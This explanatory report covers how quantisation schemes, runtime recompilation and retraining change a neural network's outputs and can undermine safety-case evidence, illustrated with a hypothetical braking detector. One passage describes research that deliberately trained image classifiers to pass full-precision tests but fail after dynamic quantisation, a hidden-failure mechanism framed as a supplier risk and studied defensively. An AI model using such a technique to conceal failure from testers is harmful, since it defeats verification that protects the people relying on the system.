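# When a change of quantisation, runtime or training invalidates the safety argument for a neural network

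## What a safety argument rests on, and what quantisation changes

A safety argument is a structured case that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Builders of aircraft, nuclear plants and cars write such arguments to persuade regulators, and to check for themselves, that they have dealt with the hazards. When the system contains a neural network, much of the case rests on tests, proofs and measurements of one version of that network. Engineers then change the network. They may quantise it, which means storing its numbers in fewer bits so that it fits a small processor. They may also recompile it for a new runtime, the software that executes the network on its target hardware, or retrain it on fresh data. A build is the exact combination of weights, number formats, scales, compiled code and hardware that runs, so each of these changes produces a different build.

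Engineers disagree about whether evidence from the old build still supports a claim about the new one. Some would verify every changed build again. Others would show that the new build differs from the old one by a bounded amount and carry the evidence over, and others would test the new build against limits fixed in advance.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Britain's nuclear industry began formally using written safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper quotes a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Strictly, the case is the argument plus all the documents behind it, though many writers use "safety case" and "safety argument" interchangeably.

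A safety argument consists of claims, evidence and assumptions. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the detector misses no more than 2% of obstacles within 50 metres". Evidence is a result that supports the claim, such as a test report. An assumption is anything else that must be true for the evidence to apply to the claim, such as that the test images resemble the road. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw these arguments, writers give assumptions their own nodes, where reviewers can see and challenge them. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) gives an example from security, the assumption that attackers cannot physically reach the system. According to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), each claim and each piece of evidence in automotive work is valid only in a specific context.

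Safety arguments usually have no node for the assumption that the system tested is the system that runs. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a widely cited method for building safety cases around learned components, covers this assumption briefly. Its template for a verification argument includes a claim that the test platform sufficiently represents the platform on which the system will operate. A companion claim for formal proofs is that the mathematical model under analysis represents the behaviour of the learnt network. The guidance develops neither claim further, so a developer who follows it knows that the assumption needs an argument but has no pattern for making one.

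For deployment, AMLAS requires developers to check their assumptions about the target hardware, test on the actual target or with real hardware in the loop wherever possible, and repeat the deployment process for every later update of the component. But its example of unsuitable hardware is a processor too weak to run a large network, which is much easier to notice than one that runs the network fast enough but returns slightly different numbers.

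### An invented example: automatic braking

A hypothetical car has an obstacle detector for automatic braking. The detector is a neural network that takes a camera frame and produces two scores, "obstacle" and "clear". The car brakes when the obstacle score is higher. Its makers claim that it brakes in time for obstacles in its lane, and they have five pieces of evidence for this claim.

1. A miss rate. The team ran 10,000 labelled test images through the detector and counted how often it classed an obstacle as clear.
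2. A robustness proof. For a set of sample images, a verification program proved that no change to the pixels below a certain size alters the answer.
3. A runtime monitor with a tuned threshold. A separate routine computes, from the network's internal values, how unusual a frame is, and hands control to the driver when the result passes a threshold. The team set the threshold using recorded drives.
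4. Fault-injection results. The team deliberately flipped bits in the network's memory and recorded how often the system caught the fault or carried on safely.
5. A worst-case execution time. This is an upper bound on how long the target processor needs for one frame.

These items depend on different parts of the build. The execution time depends on the compiled code and the processor it runs on. The robustness proof applies to a mathematical function with particular weights and may not cover the compiled code. The monitor's threshold is set on the scale of the network's internal values, so a change that shifts those values also changes how often the monitor fires. Fault injection depends on what each bit represents. Flipping the top bit of a signed 8-bit integer changes it by 128 steps, while flipping the top exponent bit of an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number multiplies or divides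 it by 2 to the power 128.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. They followed AMLAS and produced the 34 documents and artefacts it prescribes. Their requirements limit missed pedestrians to 7% within 50 metres and false detections to 0.1% per image within 80 metres, and include a monitor that rejects input unlike the training data. The network must also process at least 10 frames per second in the simulation. Borg and colleagues plan to port the system to other simulators and to physical demonstrators, and the speed would have to be measured again after each port.

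### From the reference model to the build

The reference model is the network that training produces, usually in 32-bit floating point. It rarely runs in the product unchanged. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for aircraft, in which engineers export the trained network to a description independent of the training software and then implement that description on the target platform. The description is a graph whose nodes are operations, such as convolutions, and whose edges show which result feeds which operation. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a common file format for these graphs.

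This route follows a draft aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, gives June 2026 as the target for publication and restricts the first issue to supervised networks that do not go on learning in service. The draft requires the implementation to preserve the meaning of the description. Valot and colleagues conclude that engineers who achieve this need not repeat on the target the verification they did at the end of design. Omitting that verification therefore depends on each step along the route preserving the meaning.

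Exporting a trained network can already introduce errors. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) compared how two training frameworks, Keras and PyTorch, pad the edges of an image before max pooling, an operation that keeps the largest value in each small window. Keras's "same" option adds padding on the right and bottom only, while PyTorch adds it symmetrically. Suppose a row has five values, 3, 9, 2, 4, 7, and the windows are two wide. With one padding cell on the right, the windows are (3, 9), (2, 4) and (7), and the result is 9, 4, 7. With one cell on each side, the windows are (3), (9, 2) and (4, 7), and the result is 3, 9, 7. The results differ even though the weights are identical and the layer has the same name in both frameworks. Gauffriau and colleagues point out that a valid conversion needs an explicit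 padding layer before the pooling.

Deployment tools also rewrite the network's computation graph. They often remove batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each channel using statistics gathered in training, and multiply its scaling factors into the weights of the neighbouring layer. In exact arithmetic this leaves the function unchanged, but it changes the stored weights, and any later rounding applies to the new values.

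Quantisation usually comes next, sometimes without anyone deciding to do it. Gauffriau and colleagues note that deployment software may quantise some matrix multiplications on the fly to use a particular accelerator. Compilation comes last and fixes the order of the additions and the processor instructions that carry them out. Because a computer rounds after each floating-point operation, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

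### How quantisation maps numbers

Quantisation replaces real numbers with a small set of integers. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, give the standard form, which uses evenly spaced steps. A real number x becomes an integer q:

q = clamp(round(x/s) + z)

and the approximate value comes back as:

x ≈ s(q − z)

Here s is the scale, the size of one step, and the zero point z is the integer that represents the real number zero. The clamp limits the result to the available range, which for an unsigned b-bit integer is 0 to 2^b − 1. Eight bits give 256 values and four bits give 16.

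Suppose one layer of the braking detector produces values between −1.0 and 4.1. With 8 bits, the range of 5.1 divided by 255 steps gives s = 0.02, and z = 50. The value 0.337 becomes round(16.85) + 50 = 67, which converts back to 0.34, an error of 0.003. Real zero becomes 50 and converts back to exactly zero, which is useful because networks produce many zeros and also use them for padding. A value of 5.0 would need the integer 300, so the clamp reduces the integer to 255, which converts back to 4.1.

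Quantisation introduces rounding and clipping errors. Rounding moves a value inside the range by at most half a step. Clipping affects only values outside the range, but can move them by any amount. A wider range reduces clipping but makes the steps coarser, so choosing the range means trading one error against the other. How much these errors change a network's answers varies a great deal between networks.

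Rounding also happens at each layer. An integer processor multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations (the values passed between layers), adds the products in a wider accumulator, typically 32 bits, and rounds the sum back to 8 bits for the next layer.

Engineers can read the range of the weights from the trained network. The range of the activations depends on the input, so they estimate it by running sample inputs through the network and recording the activations, a step called calibration. According to Nagel and colleagues, this usually takes 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images. The simplest rule sets the range to the smallest and largest values seen, but a single extreme value then makes the quantisation step larger for every other value. A common alternative picks the range with the least squared error and clips values outside it. Under either rule, two builds with the same weights and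 bit width can have different scales if they were calibrated on different images. If the braking team calibrated only on daytime images, headlights at night might push activations past the clipping point.

Quantisation done after training has finished is called post-training quantisation, and it needs little or no data and no labels. Quantisation-aware training instead simulates the rounding while the network trains, so that the weights adapt to it. Training works by following slopes, but a rounding function is flat except where it jumps. The usual remedy is to round on the forward pass and treat the rounding as if its slope were 1 on the backward pass. Nagel and colleagues recommend quantisation-aware training mainly for very low bit widths, where post-training methods may lose too much accuracy. It needs labelled data and longer training. It also changes the weights themselves, so the safety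 argument has to cover a network that has been retrained as well as quantised.

Teams often test a quantised network before the target hardware is available by simulating it on ordinary floating-point machines. The simulation rounds each value to the integer grid but computes in floating point between roundings. Nagel and colleagues warn that even adding two layers' outputs is hard to simulate accurately, because on the device both inputs must share one range. So a test report for "the 8-bit network" may describe a simulation of it. The assumption that the tested network is the one running on the device would then be false, and readers couldn't tell from the report's title.

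### Two independent choices

A quantisation scheme also has to settle two further matters, and people often run them together.

The first is which integer represents zero. A symmetric scheme fixes z at 0, so the range extends equally far on both sides of zero. An asymmetric scheme shifts the integer range to fit the data, as in the example above. With a signed symmetric scheme, the same layer would need a range of about ±4.1 and a step of about 0.032 instead of 0.02, and roughly a hundred of the 256 integers would represent values that never occur.

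Quantisation schemes also differ in how many values share a scale. Per-tensor quantisation uses one scale for a whole block of weights. Per-channel quantisation gives each output channel its own scale, which helps when some channels have much larger weights than others.

Neither choice settles the other, so there are four combinations. For a weight tensor with 64 output channels they look like this:

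| | Per-tensor | Per-channel |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1 scale, zero point fixed at 0 | 64 scales, zero points fixed at 0 |
| Asymmetric | 1 scale, 1 zero point | 64 scales, 64 zero points |

"Symmetric" and "per-channel" therefore describe two different settings. In practice, "symmetric versus per-channel" means a change such as asymmetric per-tensor to symmetric per-channel, which alters both settings at once. If the braking detector's miss rate shifts after such a change, the team cannot tell from the test which setting caused it.

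Certain combinations are common because they suit the hardware. Multiplying out s_w(q_w − z_w) · s_x(q_x − z_x), with w for weights and x for activations, gives a term z_w·q_x, which the processor must recompute for every input. Fixing z_w at 0 removes this term, which is why the usual advice is to combine symmetric weights with asymmetric activations. Per-channel scales are practical for weights, although some commercial chips do not support them. They are awkward for activations because the processor would have to add products on different scales.

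A record of a build should state whether quantisation is symmetric or asymmetric and whether it is per-channel or per-tensor, separately for weights and activations. Garg, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Confounding Tradeoffs for Neural Network Quantization*, found that research papers scatter or omit such details, and proposed a "quantization card" that lists them, with a separate entry for each of these two settings. They wanted fairer comparisons between methods, but the card would also help a safety reviewer see what changed between two builds.

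### Negative flips

Suppose the braking team requantises its detector and runs the 10,000 test images again. The old build classified 9,500 correctly. The new build corrects 120 of the old build's errors but misclassifies 110 images that the old one got right. Its total is 9,510, so accuracy rises from 95.0% to 95.1% despite the 110 new errors.

Those 110 images are negative flips, meaning inputs that the old build handled correctly and the new build gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term and defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test inputs that are negative flips, here 1.1%. Accuracy reflects only the difference between the 120 corrections and the 110 new errors, so it would have risen by the same 0.1 points with 10 corrections and no new errors. The paper also reports an example from retraining, in which two copies of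 an image classifier, trained from different starting weights, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the validation images.

If the total number of errors has gone down, 110 new errors don't undermine a claim about average accuracy, but they may undermine the claim that the car brakes in time, depending on which errors they are. Suppose 80 of the new errors are missed obstacles and 30 are false alarms, while the corrected errors were 30 misses and 90 false alarms. Accuracy has improved, but the detector misses 50 more obstacles. That increase would not be visible in a single accuracy figure, but separate limits for missed pedestrians and false detections, like those of Borg and colleagues, would expose it.

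An image flips when the scores change enough to use up its margin, the gap between the highest score and the next one. A count of flips leaves out the many images that lose some margin but keep their label. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) treats a related loss as a separate kind of flip, in which the new model still classifies an input correctly, but a small disturbance that did not change the old model's answer now changes the new model's. For the braking detector, this would leave the miss rate unchanged but make the robustness proof false.

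## How the choice of quantisation scheme changes a network's outputs

Two quantisation schemes with the same number of bits can change a network's outputs by very different amounts. In one published case, an 8-bit scheme reduced an image classifier's accuracy to chance, while another 8-bit scheme lowered it by less than one percentage point.

### Rounding error and clipping error

If rounding errors spread evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step, their mean square is s²/12 for a step of size s, so halving the step divides the squared rounding error by four. Clipping a value x at a limit c produces an error of x − c, and extra bits do nothing to reduce it. (Clipping here means the quantiser's own clamp. Some processors also overflow or saturate while they add up products, which is a matter for the runtime.)

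A tensor might have 1,000 weights, with 999 spaced evenly between −1 and 1 and one equal to 10. A signed symmetric 8-bit scheme stores each weight as an integer from −127 to 127. With a range of ±10, the step is 0.079 and the squared errors add up to about 0.5. With a range of ±1, the step is ten times finer, but the weight of 10 is clipped to 1, which alone adds 81 to the total squared error.

At 4 bits, clipping at ±1 is better than keeping the full range of ±10, the reverse of the result at 8 bits. The integers run only from −7 to 7, so a range of ±10 has a step of 1.43, and every weight smaller than 0.71 in magnitude rounds to zero. The total error is about 216, compared with about 83 when clipping at ±1. An engineer who lowers the bit width from 8 to 4 may therefore also need to change the rule for choosing the range.

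### Two channels on one scale

Suppose one layer of the braking detector has two output channels with two weights each. Channel 1 has the weights (10, −7) and channel 2 has (0.03, −0.02). A later layer multiplies channel 2's output by 400 and adds it to channel 1's output. Channel 2's weights are much smaller, but it contributes about as much to the sum as channel 1.

With signed 8 bits and one symmetric scale for both channels, the step is 10/127, or about 0.079. Dividing channel 2's weights by the step gives 0.38 and −0.25, and both round to zero. The channel then outputs zero for every input. If each channel has its own scale, channel 2's step is 0.03/127, its weights become the integers 127 and −85, and they survive almost unchanged. For the input (1, 1), with the inputs themselves left unrounded, the three versions compare as follows:

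| | Reference model | One shared scale | One scale per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 output | 3 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Channel 2 output | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Channel 2 output × 400 | 4 | 0 | 3.97 |
| Sum | 7 | 2.99 | 6.96 |

Suppose the team builds the shared-scale version first, with a runtime monitor that checks this sum. Ordinary frames resemble the input (1, 1) and give a sum of about 3, so the team sets the alarm threshold at 5. When an engineer later switches to per-channel scales, the sum for an ordinary frame rises to 6.96. This is far closer to the reference model's 7, and the detector may well classify better, but the sum now exceeds the threshold, so the monitor hands control to the driver on ordinary frames.

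If the later gain were −400 instead of 400, the monitor would fail in a more dangerous way, by missing an unusual frame. For an unusual frame with the input (2, 2), the shared-scale build outputs 5.98 and raises the alarm, but the per-channel build outputs −1.95 and does not.

An improvement can therefore invalidate evidence, as a deterioration can. The team tuned the threshold on a build that contained errors, so removing those errors makes the threshold wrong. They could have spotted the problem only from a record that the scale settings had changed, because every accuracy figure would have looked the same or better.

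The fault-injection results also change, by much more. Flipping the bit worth 64 in one of channel 2's stored weights changes the weight by 64 steps, which is 5.04 in the shared-scale build and 0.015 in the per-channel build. After the later gain, the sum changes by about 2,016 and 6 respectively. However, the per-channel build is more sensitive to the input. A change of 0.1 in the first input shifts its sum by 2.2, compared with 1.0 in the shared-scale build, so a robustness proof made on the shared-scale build need not hold for the per-channel build.

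### What a zero point buys

Many layers end with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A variant called ReLU6 also caps values at 6, so the activations lie between 0 and 6. An asymmetric 8-bit scheme divides that range into 255 steps of 6/255, or about 0.024. A signed symmetric scheme has to cover −6 to 6, so its step is 6/127, or about 0.047, and its negative integers go unused. Its largest rounding error is therefore about twice that of the asymmetric scheme, and its mean squared error is about four times as large.

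Nagel and colleagues note that a symmetric scheme with unsigned integers suits one-sided data like this. It gives the same step of 6/255 with the zero point fixed at 0. If a record describes the activations only as "symmetric, 8-bit", the step could therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on whether the integers are signed. A nonzero zero point is more useful when the range extends unevenly to both sides of zero.

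Asymmetric schemes lose precision when all the values are well above or well below zero, because the range has to include zero. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (Krishnamoorthi, 2018) gives the example of values between 2.1 and 3.5, for which the quantiser must widen the range to 0 to 3.5. This increases the step from 0.0055 to 0.0137, and three-fifths of the integers represent values that never occur.

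### Calibration images and range rules

Krishnamoorthi found that about 100 small batches of images are typically enough for the measured activation ranges to settle, but images outside those batches may need wider ranges.

Suppose a layer with plain ReLU produces values up to 6 on daytime images and up to 9 when headlights are in view. Calibrating on daytime images alone gives a step of 0.024, and every value between 6 and 9 becomes 6. If the team adds night images, nothing clips, but the step grows to 0.035 and daytime values round more coarsely. Night performance may improve while daytime performance falls slightly, even though the team changed only the unlabelled calibration images. A layer with ReLU6 is less sensitive to the choice of calibration images because its upper limit is fixed at 6.

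The rule that turns recorded values into a quantisation range can greatly affect accuracy at low bit widths. Nagel and colleagues compared four such rules on ResNet18, an image classifier, quantising only its activations. In floating point, the network scores 69.68% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. At 8 bits, the four rules gave between 69.54% and 69.60%. At 4 bits, three of the rules gave very different results: 18.82% when the range ran from the smallest to the largest value, 31.40% when it was chosen to minimise squared error, and 59.07% with a mixed rule.

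The mixed rule uses least squared error everywhere except the last layer, where it picks the range that best preserves the class probabilities. A classifier with many classes produces many low scores and only a few high ones. Squared error weights them all equally, so a range fitted to the low scores can distort the high ones, which determine the classifier's answer. A braking detector's margins are also measured at the last layer, so that layer's range is worth recording separately in the build record.

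### MobileNet and the 8-bit schemes, 2018 to 2020

Krishnamoorthi's 2018 measurements, made at Google, are now history as a guide to tools, but they remain the clearest demonstration that a scheme can destroy a network. He quantised weights and activations to 8 bits in several image classifiers and measured the fraction of ImageNet images they classified correctly. He varied the scheme for the weights and kept per-tensor scales for the activations. (He calls per-tensor quantisation "per-layer".)

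| Scheme for the weights | MobileNet-v1 | MobileNet-v2 | ResNet-v1-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric per-tensor | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.75 |
| Symmetric per-channel | 0.591 | 0.698 | 0.751 |
| Asymmetric per-channel | 0.703 | 0.697 | 0.751 |
| Asymmetric per-tensor, quantisation-aware training | 0.70 | 0.709 | 0.75 |
| Symmetric per-channel, quantisation-aware training | 0.707 | 0.711 | 0.75 |
| Floating point | 0.709 | 0.719 | 0.752 |

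With 1,000 classes, a score of 0.001 is no better than guessing. Quantising the weights caused nearly all of the loss, since MobileNet-v1 scored 0.708 when Krishnamoorthi quantised only its activations. He traced the problem to folding batch normalisation into the weights, which multiplies each channel's weights by γ/σ, where γ is a learned multiplier and σ is the channel's typical spread in training. A channel with a very small σ ends up with very large weights. If all channels share a scale, it has to cover those large weights, so the other channels' weights are rounded more coarsely, as channel 2's were in the example.

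The first three rows show the effects of granularity and symmetry separately. For MobileNet-v1, changing only the granularity raised the score from 0.001 to 0.703. With per-channel scales, the score was either 0.591 or 0.703, depending on the symmetry. Symmetry had almost no effect on MobileNet-v2, and both settings had almost no effect on ResNet-v1-50. So a team can't assume a setting is harmless because it was harmless in another network, even one from the same family.

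A network that is robust to 8-bit quantisation may not be robust to 4-bit quantisation. When Krishnamoorthi reduced the weights of ResNet-v1-50 to 4 bits, its accuracy was 0.002 with asymmetric per-tensor scales and 0.54 with symmetric per-channel scales. With quantisation-aware training, it reached 0.732. All his accuracy figures come from simulated quantisation, so they show the effect of the schemes rather than the behaviour of any particular chip.

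A year later, Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, repaired MobileNetV2 without retraining it or using per-channel scales. Because ReLU(sx) = s·ReLU(x) for any positive s, engineers can divide one channel's weights by s and multiply the next layer's weights that read this channel by s without changing the network's function in exact arithmetic. To make the channel's weight ranges in the two layers equal, they set s = √(r₁/r₂), where r₁ is the range in the first layer and r₂ the range in the next.

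In the two-channel example, channel 2's largest weight is 0.03 and its later gain is 400, so s = √(0.03/400) = 0.00866. Dividing the weights by s gives (3.46, −2.31), and multiplying the gain by s gives 3.46. The same step changes channel 1's weights to (3.16, −2.21) and its gain to 3.16. One shared 8-bit scale now fits both channels, and the sum for the input (1, 1) is 6.99, compared with 2.99 before rescaling and 7 in the reference model.

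On MobileNetV2, the method raised the 8-bit per-tensor score from 0.12% to 69.91%. Also moving large constant offsets into the next layer raised it to 70.92%. The floating-point network scored 71.72%, and the network with per-channel quantisation scored 70.65%. The repair also worked for an object detector built on MobileNetV2, which is closer to the braking case. Plain 8-bit quantisation reduced the detector's mean average precision, a standard detection score, from 68.47% to 10.63%, and the repair brought it back to 67.91%.

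Equalisation barely changes the network's outputs but greatly changes its internal values. For the input (1, 1), channel 2's value rises from 0.01 to 1.15. A monitor that reads this channel directly would need a new threshold, even though the detector's answers hardly change.

The same paper shows how an average can hide a broken channel. Rounding errors do not always cancel out, so they can shift a layer's average output. If ε is the difference between the quantised and original weights, the shift is ε times the average input, a constant that the engineer can subtract. This correction alone raised the broken MobileNetV2's accuracy from 0.12% to 52.02%. In the two-channel example, with an average input of (1, 1), it would add 0.01 back to the silenced channel. The sum would then be right for the input (1, 1), but for (1, 0) channel 2 would still contribute 4 instead of 12.

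Later training methods made even stricter schemes accurate. Jain, Gural and colleagues (2020), in *Trained Quantization Thresholds for Accurate and Efficient Fixed-Point Inference*, trained the clipping limits together with the weights. Training narrows the limits when most values fall inside them, which gives finer steps, and widens them when many fall outside. With symmetric per-tensor scales restricted to powers of two, their MobileNet-v1 scored 71.1%, the same as in floating point, after fewer than five passes through the training data. Two builds both described as "MobileNet-v1, 8-bit, per-tensor" can therefore score 0.1% and 71.1%.

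Krishnamoorthi observed that in quantisation-aware training, the floating-point weights behind the quantised ones tend to drift towards the boundaries between two integers. A very small change to those weights, such as averaging them over several training steps, can then push many of them over a boundary, and he saw accuracy drop for that reason.

### Current 8-bit and 4-bit formats

Large language models have led engineers to use floating-point formats with very few bits. FP8 stores each number in 8 bits, including its exponent, so the values it can represent are close together near zero and further apart at large magnitudes. A 4-bit float can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make so few values usable, the newer formats give each short block of numbers its own scale. MXFP4, an open industry standard, uses blocks of 32 and restricts the scale to powers of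 two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, with a finer 8-bit floating-point scale for each block and another scale for the whole tensor.

With small blocks, an outlier affects only the values in its own block, but within that block the two-channel problem is worse at 4 bits than at 8. If the largest value in a block maps to 6, everything below about 4% of that value rounds to zero, compared with 0.4% in a signed 8-bit scheme. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVFP4's smaller blocks and finer scales round fewer small values to zero than MXFP4 does.

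*Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) tested one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in all these formats on four benchmarks, with both weights and activations quantised. The INT4 build used a 16-bit scale for each group of 32 values.

| Format | Average score, plain rounding | School maths problems, plain rounding | Average score, worst to best method |
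|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 78.93 | 85.06 | not applicable |
| INT8 | 78.73 | 84.80 | 78.53 to 78.73 |
| FP8 | 78.65 | 84.70 | 78.58 to 78.65 |
| INT4 | 73.11 | 74.68 | 73.11 to 74.75 |
| NVFP4 | 74.73 | 78.39 | 73.70 to 75.84 |
| MXFP4 | 69.32 | 67.85 | 62.90 to 73.65 |

At 8 bits, the choice of format and method barely affected these scores. At 4 bits both mattered, and scores fell more on some tasks than on others. Plain rounding to MXFP4 lowered scores by 17 points on the maths problems and by fewer than 5 on a test of resolving pronouns, so an average over the four benchmarks would badly understate the damage to a system that does arithmetic. Some differences are within noise, since the averages varied over five random seeds by about 0.3 points for NVFP4 and about 1 point for INT4.

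The results in the table come from simulated quantisation. When Egiazarian and colleagues ran the model with real 4-bit arithmetic, it kept 0.2 to 0.3% less of its original accuracy than in simulation. They also found that larger models lose less accuracy. None of the four benchmarks measures whether a model still refuses dangerous requests.

The last column reflects the recipe, which is the engineers' term for everything they do around the format. Some recipes use GPTQ, which rounds the weights column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error so far. A stored weight can then end up more than half a step from its original value, so an argument that assumes the half-step bound for each weight would rest on a false premise. Rotation, another common technique, mixes the values in a block so that one large value spreads over many, and a matching rotation of the weights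 cancels it in exact arithmetic. With plain rounding, rotation raised the MXFP4 average from 69.32 to 70.45 and lowered the NVFP4 average from 74.73 to 74.05.

Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, confirmed this reversal on six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Rotating in blocks of 32 raised scores by 1.17 points on average for MXFP4 and lowered them by 0.45 for NVFP4. The spread between recipes within one format was at least as large as the gap between the two formats. On the maths problems, their best MXFP4 build of the Llama model scored 79.6, compared with 75.7 for the best that Egiazarian and colleagues had reported.

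The rule for choosing a block's scale has to balance rounding error against clipping. MXFP4's standard rule picks the power of two that brings the block's largest value to between 4 and 8, but the largest value the format can represent is 6. If the largest value is 7.9, the rule gives a scale of 1 and clips 7.9 to 6. Frumkin and colleagues propose a rule called Midmax, which doubles the scale if the scaled maximum is 7 or more. The 7.9 then becomes 8, but a value of 0.4 in the same block, which the old scale would have stored as 0.5, rounds to zero. Midmax improved accuracy in 67% of the configurations they tried, and the average gain was 0.12 points.

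NVFP4 also has competing scale rules. *ScaleSweep* (2026) describes the usual one, which divides the largest value in the tensor by 448 × 6 to get the tensor's scale, then scales each block so that its largest value lands near 6. A single extreme value in the tensor therefore changes how every block's scale rounds. *SOAR* (2026) lists alternatives, including a rule that sometimes maps a block's largest value to 4 instead of 6, and a method that reuses the redundant second code for zero to store an extra value. A format's name leaves much of the scheme unspecified, so a build record also needs the recipe and the scale rule.

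Using more bits for the activations can remove the measured loss. Frumkin and colleagues kept 4-bit weights and raised the activations to 6 bits, and the Llama model then scored 85.7 on the maths problems, against 85.4 for their 16-bit version. However, they did not count negative flips, and there could have been many even though the scores were nearly equal.

### Ranges that depend on the input

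So far, the braking detector has used static quantisation, which sets the activation ranges during calibration and then keeps them fixed. Dynamic quantisation computes the ranges for each input. This avoids the clipping that poor calibration causes, but one extreme value increases the quantisation step for the whole layer. If a layer's largest activation is usually 6 and a reflection pushes one value to 60, the step for that frame grows from 0.024 to 0.24, and every activation below 0.12 becomes zero. Tests on images without such reflections would miss this loss of precision.

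Frank and Ardis (2025) looked for the worst case in *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization*. In their set-up, a small second network, called the policy, uses each image to set how many bits each layer's activations get, within a fixed total. They trained some pairs of network and policy, called robust, to keep the full-precision answers after quantisation, and others, called detrimental, to change them. They also trained both kinds to stay accurate in full precision at recognising 37 breeds of cats and dogs.

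The clearest result is for ResNet18 at an average of about 6.5 bits per layer. The robust network scored 88.17% in full precision and lost 0.22 points when quantised. The detrimental network scored 88.09% and lost 24.39 points at the same average. Testing the accuracy of the full-precision networks would not have distinguished them. Other detrimental pairs lost up to 78 points, but many of those networks were already weaker before quantisation, which makes them less convincing examples of a failure that full-precision testing would miss.

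This result proves that such networks can exist but does not estimate how often they arise by accident. Frank and Ardis had to train for the failure, which depended on combining that particular network with the detrimental policy. The ordinary ResNet18 they started from still scored 87.68% under the detrimental policy. The detrimental network scored 87.08% under the robust policy and 82.50% when the bits were assigned at random. The finding is most relevant to networks from untrusted suppliers, who could deliver a model that passes every full-precision test and fails once the customer quantises it.

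In ResNet18 the damage began about three-quarters of the way through the network, in layers where most activations lie near zero and a few are very large. This suggests that a team could check for such layers. In two of them, quantisation raised the share of zeros by 15 to 20 percentage points. Frank and Ardis suggest setting the quantisation range by a percentile instead of the extreme values, or leaving the few critical layers in full precision. They also tried to identify the brittle network before quantisation by testing it on images degraded by blurring, rotation and other changes. The brittle network tended to score lower than the robust one, but the differences were small and came from a single pair of networks.

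## How recompiling for a new runtime changes outputs

A network can give different outputs on two runtimes even if its weights and quantisation scheme stay the same. Most differences come from rounding and are tiny, so they change an answer only when its margin is close to zero. Others come from faults in a compiler, a converter or a build recipe, and these can break a network on ordinary inputs.

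### Adding the same numbers in a different order

A 32-bit floating-point number, also called single precision, holds 24 significant bits, so above 2^24 it cannot represent every whole number. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a paper on how formal verification tools miss such effects, gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. In single precision the result is 0, because 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. In double precision, which holds 53 significant bits, it is 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the subtraction comes first.

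One output of a convolution can be the sum of thousands of products. Processors use SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) instructions to handle several products at a time, keep partial sums and combine them at the end. A processor that handles eight numbers at once groups the products differently from one that handles sixteen, so it rounds at different points. Dividing the work among cores also changes the grouping.

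In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme ran trained image classifiers on the same inputs across 75 platforms, all using the same version of TensorFlow. The platforms produced up to 26 different sets of class probabilities for one model and input. Each of the 64 CPU platforms repeated its own output exactly, but together they produced 3 to 16 different outputs, depending on the model.

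The output depended on the number of cores as well as the type of processor. With two cores, Intel's Ice Lake processor gave a unique output. With four, it gave the same output as two older Intel generations, because each core's share of the work was too small for Ice Lake's widest instructions. If the braking team moved its detector from a two-core to a four-core version of the same chip, it would have a new build.

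GPUs add another source of variation because their libraries contain several algorithms for convolution. Some, such as the Winograd method, transform the numbers to reduce the number of multiplications, which loses a little precision. TensorFlow timed the available algorithms just before the first inference and kept the fastest, so the choice depended on what else the machine was doing. On one NVIDIA P100, Schlögl and colleagues ran the same model on the same data 33 times and got four different outputs.

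### Fused operations and approximated functions

Many processors can compute a × b + c in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds once at the end. Separate instructions round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant decimal digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the processor first rounds the product, 1.0201, to 1.02, and 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end. The fused result is more accurate but still different, and a new compiler version or optimisation setting may be enough to switch between the two.

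Operator fusion works on whole layers, merging neighbouring operations into one routine. The routine can keep an intermediate value at full width instead of rounding it to 16 or 8 bits and storing it. A runtime monitor that needs that value may then be unable to read it.

Folding batch normalisation into a convolution is also a fusion. ONNX Runtime, which executes networks in the ONNX format, does this by default during quantisation, for historical reasons. ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models* recommends doing it beforehand, because folding during quantisation may change the graph so much that engineers can't match the quantised network's tensors to the original's and find where accuracy was lost.

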